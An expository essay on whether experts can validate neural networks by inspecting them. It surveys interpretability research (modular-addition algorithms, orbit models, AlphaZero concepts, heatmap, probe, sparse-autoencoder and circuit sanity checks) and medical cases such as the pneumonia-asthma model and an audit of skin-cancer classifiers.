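An expert who expected schoolbook addition would look for steps that add the two numbers, compare the total with 113, and subtract 113 if the total is too large. The network contains no such steps, so the expert would reject it even though it works. If someone then explained the circle method, the expert might adopt it as the new standard, but that standard would also be too narrow.

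Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some used a different method. They named this new method the Pizza, and the one that Nanda and colleagues had found they named the Clock. A Pizza network also puts *a* and *b* on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 2 is on the same line through the centre as the point halfway between 7 and 8, and both pairs add up to 3 on the clock. Every possible sum has its own line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. The network can find the answer by working out which line the halfway point is closest to.

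The score for an answer *c* is now |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)). The second factor is the Clock's formula. The first shrinks to zero as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 add up to 8, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but the halfway point of both pairs is the centre, so the network cannot distinguish the two sums from it. The network compensates by using several circles, each with different pairs opposite each other. A Pizza network got 32.8% of answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three, and the complete network got them all right.

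Both kinds of network arrange the numbers in neat circles, so an expert who saw only the circles could not tell which method a network uses. Zhong and colleagues told them apart partly by fitting both formulas to one network's scores, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. A reviewer who had tried only the Clock formula might have accepted 75% as a reasonable fit and approved the wrong explanation.

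Symmetry could also mislead an expert, because a symmetry of the task has to hold for a network's answers but need not hold for each step. Since *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, an expert might expect a network to treat its two inputs alike throughout. A Pizza network does, because it starts by averaging them. But in a Clock network, a small shift in the point for *a* usually affects the score differently from the same shift in the point for *b*. Swapping the inputs doesn't change either network's answer.

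The more a network's design relied on attention, a component of transformers, the more likely it was to learn the Clock. The Clock has to multiply numbers, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which simpler layers can compute. But by the researchers' strict definition, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged numbers in circles at all, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left these for future study, so they didn't work out how most of the successful networks solved even this simple task.

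The circle method appears in quite different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, which learned to add numbers presented as pictures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for the task. Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one method or two depends on how detailed the description is. Both place numbers on circles and select the answer with the matching angle, but only the more detailed description shows the Pizza's weakness on opposite pairs, which a safety reviewer would want to know about.

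An expert therefore has to judge whether a method is valid, not whether it is familiar. A mathematician can check this for addition by working through the formula. Judging validity is much harder for a task like reading scans, which has no formula to check against.

### Good predictions without the expected law

A network can also predict well while apparently lacking the structure an expert would expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun, then trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

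According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A physicist might expect the network to represent this force, or at least the masses, distances and velocities that determine the motion. Vafa and colleagues tested this without looking inside the network. They reasoned that a network already using these quantities should need only a few examples to learn to report the force. They trained it further on our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

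They then repeated the test on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. For five samples of systems, they got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass, and not on the distance.

A planet's path around a much heavier sun reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, which could have made the test impossible for the network. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including the true force at two points on each test orbit, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law for all five samples, so the test itself was feasible.

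They found something similar in the board game Othello. Several types of network learned to predict moves from records of games, and their top choice was legal more than 99% of the time. When the researchers trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network had apparently kept only as much information about the board as it needed to find legal moves. An expert who wanted to use the network for something else, such as working out who is winning, would need it to keep more of that information.

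Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, explained the orbit result differently. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so their network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the released weights and found that it had learned this only roughly. The points of a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that represents distances inaccurately can hardly compute a force that depends on them.

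Liu and colleagues then trained their own networks on simpler orbits, supplying the positions as ordinary numbers and adding noise during training to make the networks more robust. To see what the networks represented, they measured how well a weighted sum of a network's activations could reproduce a given quantity, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Networks that saw the last 100 positions represented the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). The reverse was true for networks that saw only the last two positions (0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse).

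The first kind of network resembles Johannes Kepler's astronomy, which described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. This kind of network also made the more accurate long-range predictions. Liu argued in a blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, that more than one internal model of the world can be valid. People can predict the path of a ball, for example, without solving Newton's equations.

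This reply doesn't establish that the original network used ellipses. Liu and colleagues found ellipses in their own networks, trained on different inputs, and showed only that the quantities were present, not that the networks used them. The original network also tracked distance poorly, which would be a problem for ellipses as well as for forces. Still, the experiments are good evidence that networks can learn either structure, depending on how much of the past their inputs cover.

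Which structure is sensible depends on what the network is used for. An ellipse is a good basis for predicting the path of a planet that orbits a single sun, but it would fail for a spacecraft passing close to several moons, whose path has to be calculated from the forces. Liu makes a similar point about chaotic motion, and Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would perform better in situations unlike its training data. A physicist who rejected the ellipse network because it doesn't represent force might be judging it by the requirements of a task it will never be used for.

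### When the network knows more than the expert

Physicists know Newton's law and can check for it, but in some fields the best networks are better than any human expert. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), its network nevertheless represents many human chess concepts. Nanda and colleagues, describing this work, write that AlphaZero learned many of them quickly, between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. This overlap with human concepts is encouraging because training did not reward the network for thinking like a person. But a search for human concepts cannot find concepts that humans lack.

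In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, which chooses a move by using its network to search through possible continuations of the game. They compared the continuation it preferred with others it had rejected, and looked for a pattern of network activity that was consistently stronger for the preferred one. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept.

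The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of the network. After training on positions that illustrated the concept, the weaker network had to choose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The researchers also compared network activity on AlphaZero's games with activity on human games, and dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because they were not clearly more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

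Four top grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, before and after studying AlphaZero's moves in example positions. All four did better afterwards. In one example position, most players would capture with a rook on the side of the board where they are attacking. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side.

Four players are a small sample, and practice with the puzzles could explain some of the improvement. The researchers had also selected concepts that another network could learn from examples, so the result is weak evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. It does suggest that experts can understand some of a stronger network's concepts if someone teaches them.

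It also suggests that even the best experts' first reactions can be wrong. A grandmaster who saw the queen's retreat before the lesson might well have called it a mistake. Chess players can settle such a disagreement by playing on from the position. A radiologist who disagrees with a network about which marks on a scan matter may have to wait for a biopsy, or for years of follow-up. Until then, the radiologist doesn't know whether the network has a fault or is using a real sign that radiologists have missed. Where networks outperform experts, an expert's objection is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the network is wrong.

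### Do good networks have to be understandable?

Inspection can succeed only if a network contains something that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that when a network generalises, meaning that it does well on cases it has not seen before, people can understand the algorithm it has learned. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that if it is false, attempts to reverse engineer networks cannot succeed.

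Their argument that networks contain explanations at all is based on compression. The world is full of regularities, and so are the examples people use to train networks. A network that handles new cases well must have learned some of these regularities, since it can't have stored the answers. Regularities also allow short descriptions. For example, an equation for a swinging pendulum is much shorter than a table of its positions. On this view, a good explanation of a network is a short description of the regularities it has learned. The addition network fits this view well because five circles replaced thousands of memorised answers.

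However, people can't always understand a short description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that a zip file is shorter than the original file but not obviously easier to understand. They also accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. Vafa and colleagues cite two analyses that found a "bag of heuristics" instead of one coherent method, one in a network trained on Othello and the other in language models doing arithmetic. An expert might understand each rule in such a bag but would still have to work out what happens when many of them apply at once.

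Inspection also faces a practical obstacle. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain a one-layer network that does a single kind of sum, and they thought researchers would have to automate the analysis before applying it to larger networks. Bloomfield and Rushby have the same kind of practical doubts about inspection.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each network has only one true explanation, made up of the quantities it computes. They count an explanation as faithful only if it matches the network's activity layer by layer, as well as its outputs. A task can still have several valid structures. The Clock and the Pizza give the same answers, but the Clock is a false description of a Pizza network. Experts should therefore be open to any valid method, while the researchers who advise them have to identify the one a particular network uses. That may be a mixture,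 since Zhong and colleagues suspect that some networks run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

A safety case requires the principle to be true only of the network it covers. If experts can't make sense of that network, it may use a method too unfamiliar for them to understand, or it may have no coherent method. Either way, they have no grounds for approving it, and engineers would have to rely on safeguards outside the network.

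## How is the structure made visible, and what can go wrong on the way?

An expert judges a network from an account that takes several steps to produce, and mistakes can enter at each one. First, a tool turns the network's weights or activity into something people can look at, such as a coloured map or a list of features. Next, a researcher, or often a language model, describes the result in words. The expert then compares the description with what they know about the task and reaches a verdict.

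Suppose a radiologist is told that a network has a feature for irregular lesion borders, and judges that this makes sense. That judgment is justified only if every earlier step worked. The tool may have found a pattern in the scans that has nothing to do with what the network learned. The feature may be real but respond to only some irregular borders, so the description is too broad. Or the description may be accurate, but the network may not use the feature when it makes a diagnosis. Knowing about lesions doesn't help the radiologist notice any of these mistakes, because the description is the same in each case.

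### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations, which describe the network correctly, from plausible ones, which convince people. A program that has learned to imitate human explanations will sound convincing but may not describe the network correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the prediction was made.

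Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings should play no part in measuring faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches the network. Anyone who could judge that would already understand the network and wouldn't need the explanation, so the ratings only measure how plausible the explanation seems. Checking whether explanations help people do their job doesn't solve this. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the network is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the network and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the network works.

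A radiologist can judge whether a described method is a good way to read scans, and no test of faithfulness can replace that judgement. But the central difficulty for expert inspection is that this judgement is about the description, and it applies to the network only if someone has separately shown that the description is faithful. Designing a network to be readable doesn't remove the need to show this. Ward and Habli called the explanation of the eye-disease system faithful by definition, but Jacovi and Goldberg treat any such claim as something people still have to verify.

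An explanation is simpler than the network it describes, so it leaves something out and can't be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular task or kind of input. Researchers haven't agreed on how to do this. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available measures rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models. A more basic check is to run a tool on a network that has learned nothing and see whether the tool still produces a convincing explanation.

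### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours the parts of an input that mattered most to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for an answer would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Other methods cover up parts of the image and record how the score changes. A heatmap can support the claim that a network depends on the right inputs, but it doesn't show which of their features it uses. If a heatmap highlights a lesion, the network could be responding to the lesion's shape, its texture or just its brightness.

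Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took networks trained to recognise images and replaced their weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what a network has learned, so a heatmap that reflects its learning should change. Plain gradient maps changed, as did maps from GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. But maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, showed no change however many layers were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a network. An expert who saw the outline of a bird, or of a lesion, might well conclude that the network was looking at the right thing.

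In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

Some methods gave mixed results. One of them multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have a value of zero, so the product is zero whatever the network has learned, and the digit stands out. When the weights were randomized, these maps still showed the object's shape, but the parts marked as counting for or against the answer were unrelated to those in the original map. People looking only at the shape would miss this change.

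Later work has partly defended heatmaps. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. These include DeepLIFT, which Jia and colleagues used on their ventilator network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's result depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the right answer, plain gradients and Guided Backprop both highlighted the correct object and passed the test. So a method that fails on one task may still work on another. Developers now use the randomisation test to check new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

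Passing the test shows only that a heatmap depends on the weights. The heatmap could still highlight the wrong pixels. A more direct check is to replace the heatmap's highest-ranked pixels and see how fast the network's score falls. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 15 heatmap methods this way and found that the ranking of the methods depended heavily on what replaced the pixels.

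To see why, suppose a network computes a score by multiplying two pixel values, 10 and 2, by weights of 1 and 3 and adding the results. The pixels contribute 10 and 6 to the score. Replacing a pixel with zero removes its contribution, so this version of the check favours a heatmap that ranks the first pixel higher, as gradient times input does. Adding noise changes the score in proportion to the weight, which favours a heatmap that ranks the second pixel higher, as the plain gradient does. Picard and colleagues proved that for all such simple networks, the best method depends in this way on how the pixels are changed. For complex networks, the replacements that remove the most information also produce images unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

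Networks that perform equally well can also have different heatmaps. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained several types of network to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. Several reached about 80% of the best performance possible given how inconsistent human ratings are. Retraining the same type of network from a different random start usually left its heatmaps much the same, but different types mostly produced different heatmaps. A sensible heatmap from one network is therefore little evidence about another that performs just as well. The heatmaps could still be right, since the networks may have relied on different parts of the image.

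### Probes

A probe is a small separate model that researchers use to look for a quantity they have named in advance. They record the network's activity on many inputs for which they know the quantity, then train the probe to predict the quantity from that activity. Liu and colleagues used probes to look for ellipses and forces in their orbit networks. If a probe works on new inputs, the activity contains information about the quantity, but that information may already have been in the input.

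*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way to check whether the information comes from training. The title refers to a study from 2009, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. That mistake came from running many comparisons without correcting for chance. For neural networks, the paper recommends the following test:

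1. Apply the tool to the trained network and score the result, for example by the probe's accuracy.
2. Replace the network's weights with random numbers, apply the same tool and score it again.
3. Repeat this with *B* random networks, and count the number, *k*, that score at least as well as the trained one.
4. Calculate *p* = (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1).

If training made no difference, *p* would fall below 5% at most 5% of the time. With *B* random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 networks are just enough to get *p* below 5%, and 100 can bring it down to about 1%.

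The paper applies this test to BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random networks, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed the test. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can still learn from the individual words. The layers that failed may therefore contain plenty of information about parts of speech, but there is no sign that training put it there.

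A third experiment looked for the latitude and longitude of places in Pythia, a small language model. This time the random networks kept the trained model's initial representations of words, and only their later layers were random. The initial representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the figure fell to about 38% by the last random layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. So training had added something, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

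Even when a probe passes this test, the network may not use the quantity the probe reads. An expert who hears that a network "represents the patient's oxygen level" may assume that the network uses that level to reach its answer.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what people think to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces its own list of features. The autoencoder relies on the idea that a network can represent more features than it has units. Each feature is a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many units, and only a few features are active at a time.

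Let **x** be the activity of one layer on one input. The autoencoder is a second network that gives each feature *j* a direction **d**ⱼ and works out how strongly the feature is active, *z*ⱼ, which is zero for most features. It then rebuilds the layer's activity by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its strength (and usually a constant):

**x̂** = *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

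Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many inputs:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|)

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activity. The second is a penalty for using many features at once, and λ sets how much it counts. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. There may be tens of thousands of features or more, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one from the texts that activate it most strongly.

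These features are candidates for the intermediate quantities that a network represents. But the formula rewards only a compact reconstruction of the activity, so a feature may mean nothing to people or have no effect on the network's output.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders find the right features when those features are already known. They created artificial activity from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activity, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This seriously limits the method's use for safety, because a hazard may well depend on a rare feature.

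Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on a real language model, but fixed some parts at their random starting values or limited how far they could move from them. These restricted versions scored nearly as well as ordinary ones. On a scale up to 1, they scored 0.87 for how well descriptions matched the features, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. High scores are therefore weak evidence that the features are the network's own. The result doesn't show that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing, because one of the restrictions let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves a lot of room for learning.

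Language models with random weights give a similar result. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on such models, and descriptions of the resulting features often scored about as well as those from trained models. But most features in the random models responded to only one or a few words, at every depth, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words. An expert should therefore be more impressed by a feature for an idea that people can express in many ways than by a feature for a single word.

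The list of features also depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of the same language model, but with different starting weights. Only 30% of the features appeared in both. An expert might therefore approve one list and never see most of the other. However, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and predict the output. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording. Researchers can therefore train several autoencoders and show experts mainly the features that recur.

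A feature may also miss cases that its description covers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature responded to them. Of 1,347 features with very high interpretability scores, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 to no more than a fifth. People who compared the texts without knowing their source judged 79% of the missed ones indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% for real examples.

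Most well-described features worked as expected, but a safety argument could depend on one of the exceptions. A feature for "harmful requests" might miss some harmful requests. One known cause is that a more specific feature activates instead of the general one, as when a feature for algebra is active and the one for mathematics is not. Tian and colleagues also found that features missed more cases, on average, in autoencoders with more features. They could test only about a fifth of the features they sampled from their largest autoencoder, because the rest were too rare or didn't respond reliably to shortened versions of their own examples.

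Some of the network's features may be missing from the list. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an experiment on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. O'Neill and colleagues, who work at the company Parsed, suggest training autoencoders on a single subject. Theirs, trained on medical text, explained up to 20% more of the variation in activity than general-purpose ones and had features for specific topics such as infectious mononucleosis. This should give a medical expert more to judge. But even if the expert finds no feature for a hospital's stamp, the network may still use the stamp.

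### Circuits and interventions

To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change part of its activity and check whether the output changes as expected. They can switch a feature off, strengthen it, or replace its value with the one it had on another input. To identify a circuit, they look for a small set of parts that still produces the right output when everything else is switched off. Interventions like these can support a claim about the procedure a network follows, as when Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the addition network.

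Interventions can mislead when a network has more than one way of reaching the same answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two units, A and B, copy the same input, which is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches off B, the output is still correct, so A alone looks like the complete circuit. Switching off A instead makes B look like the complete circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size.

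In a network that reads medical scans, part A might respond to a lesion and part B to the stamp of a hospital that treats the most serious cases. If the lesion and the stamp always occur together in the test scans, a researcher could switch off B, find that the network still works, and show a radiologist a circuit that contains only the lesion. The radiologist would approve it, but in use the full network would still report disease whenever a scan had the stamp.

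The solution in the small example is to switch each unit on separately when the input is 0. The output changes to 1 each time, which shows that both units matter. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the different routes. Switching off a part that matters can also have no visible effect, because other parts compensate. The paper also lists problems that other researchers have reported, including circuits that vary with small choices in the experiment or fail on new kinds of input.

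### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers sometimes go further and claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. An expert could judge this claim more easily than a list of features, because an algorithm is a complete procedure. Researchers usually test the claim by checking whether interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm.

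Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested this with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. To test whether a network does this, researchers run it on a second sentence whose giver is named first. They take the part of the network's activity that supposedly records the giver's position and insert it into the run on the original sentence. With the position changed, the algorithm would answer "Kristi", and the network should too if it works the same way. The score is the share of swaps in which the two answers match.

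It is hard to find the part of the activity to swap, so researchers train a map that converts the layer's activity into a new set of numbers, a few of which stand for the giver's position. They swap those numbers and convert the result back into layer activity. The simplest maps select individual units. Linear maps can select directions across many units, and non-linear maps can rearrange the activity in far more complicated ways.

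Sutter and colleagues proved that if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, some map will match a network perfectly to any algorithm for the task. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can;
- each layer's activity still determines exactly which input the network received;
- each layer can produce any of the possible outputs, given the right activity;
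- the network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network solves the task.

A sufficiently powerful map can then carry out the algorithm's computation itself. Since the activity identifies the input, the map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would output and produce activity that makes the network give that answer.

Their experiments suggest that an algorithm can match a network that can't solve the task. With a non-linear map, the algorithm for the mango sentence matched language models with random weights on 100% of swaps. It could also match small trained models that had never learned the task, though less well. An expert who saw only these scores would have approved a sensible algorithm in a network that had learned nothing. On a different task, however, one of the algorithms stayed at about 50% with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues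 attribute to their non-linear map not being powerful enough.

Restricting the map makes a match more informative. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on a fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's own ability. Allowing only linear maps makes sense if networks store information along directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a quantity that a pretrained large language model both used and stored non-linearly, although some small networks do store information that way. A linear map could miss a real structure in such a network.

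Linear maps can also mislead. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, they sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the right answer, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can combine unrelated features to imitate the quantity researchers are looking for. More flexible maps increase the risk. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. An expert in English grammar would reject that explanation, but might miss a false link that made sense.

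Another useful restriction is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names, it mostly failed on sentences with different names. Researchers can also try the same type of map on random networks, where a good match would show that the map is too powerful. Finally, they can compare rival algorithms, as Zhong and colleagues did with the Clock and the Pizza.

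## Has expert inspection found real faults?

People with medical knowledge have found serious faults in trained models by examining what the models rely on. The best-known case concerns pneumonia, but nobody saw that fault in a neural network.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. For one set of patients, they scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while logistic regression scored 0.77.

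Another method produced if-then rules, including one that assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. In fact, asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous. The rule fitted the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might turn away people who urgently needed treatment.

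The researchers could see this fault in the rules and in the logistic regression, which counted asthma as lowering the risk. Caruana and colleagues only infer that the neural networks had certainly learned the same pattern, because the rules contained it. That is likely, since the networks learned from the same kind of data. Once someone suspected the fault, they could have tested the networks by adding asthma to patients' records and seeing whether the predicted risk fell.

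The researchers could have dealt with the asthma problem by retraining the networks without the asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also get aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The project chose logistic regression instead, despite its lower accuracy. The case is good evidence for using models that people can read, but it doesn't show that experts can find faults inside a neural network.

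Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a model that was both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient:

score = constant + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₄₆(*x*₄₆) + 10 terms for pairs of facts

Each *f* is a curve that a doctor can look at, such as risk plotted against age. Adding 1 to the score multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The model's performance was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody on the original project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive treatment, but left it for others to investigate. People who read the rules in the 1990s had therefore caught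 one of at least three suspicious patterns in the data.

Even the asthma pattern is a fault only for some uses. In the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the original model good for health insurers, who want to know how patients fare under the care they normally get. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Like the physicist judging the orbit network, a doctor judging this model has to know what it is for.

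### Five skin cancer classifiers

Dermatologists have examined neural networks directly. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five programs that try to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*). Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection were smartphone apps. ModelDerm and DeepDerm were academic. A later version of ModelDerm was approved in Europe, and DeepDerm was a reproduction of a network famous for matching dermatologists. The fifth program was modeled on the winner of a 2020 competition.

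Heatmaps are a poor tool for this task because many of the relevant signs, such as colour and texture, overlap or spread across the whole image. DeGrave and colleagues instead trained a second network, a generator, to alter photographs of skin. They trained it to produce images that looked real, stayed close to the original and moved the classifier's score to a chosen level. The generator could make two versions of one photograph, one that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant. The differences between them show what the classifier responds to. An earlier form of the method could also change details that didn't affect the classifier, so the researchers modified it to prevent this.

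The researchers trained ten generators, two for each classifier. One was for ordinary photographs and the other for dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. They kept only pairs whose two images the classifier placed on opposite sides of its threshold and that had no obvious visual defects. This left 192 original images, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

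Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, examined the pairs independently, without knowing which image the classifier had rated malignant or which classifier they were auditing. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and named every difference they noticed. Each described the differences in their own words for the first 100 pairs. The researchers then turned these descriptions into a list that the dermatologists could choose from and add to. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so the full audit would have taken each of them about 24 hours.

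The main differences they named range from accepted signs of melanoma to effects of the camera:

| Difference between the two images | Effect on the classifiers | Medical view |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Accepted sign of melanoma |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Accepted sign |
| Irregular network of pigment | More malignant for three classifiers on dermoscopic images | Accepted sign |
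| Blue-white veil over the lesion | More malignant for some classifiers | Specific sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | May reflect age or exposure to the sun, but appears in no diagnostic guideline |
| Redness around the lesion | Depends on the classifier and kind of image | Occurs with melanoma and with harmless lesions |
| Hair | Usually more benign on dermoscopic images | May hint at where the lesion is on the body |
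| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant | Could reflect lighting or the patient's skin tone, and either is a concern |
| Pinker image | Depends on the classifier | Lighting or colour balance, almost certainly undesirable |

Darker lesions came up most often, in more than half of the pairs. All five classifiers therefore relied on something a dermatologist would approve of, but also responded to things a dermatologist would not use.

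The researchers then tested one of these findings without the generators or the dermatologists, using a formula to shift the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the audit had indicated. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to change the verdict on a borderline lesion. This strongly confirms the finding about colour. The other findings depend on the generated images, because no existing tool could reliably add or remove a feature such as an irregular pigment network without changing anything else.

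How often a classifier agreed with the dermatologists was a poor guide to its accuracy. Scanoma's choices matched theirs most often when the task was to pick the more malignant-looking image in a pair, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma. None of the five did well on a separate set of 282 photographs that included more dark skin and rarer conditions. Scanoma also classified one harmless lesion as malignant, partly because it was dark and had an irregular pigment network. The dermatologists among the authors said they would have ordered a biopsy of it. A classifier can rely on the right signs and still often be wrong, because those signs can mislead.

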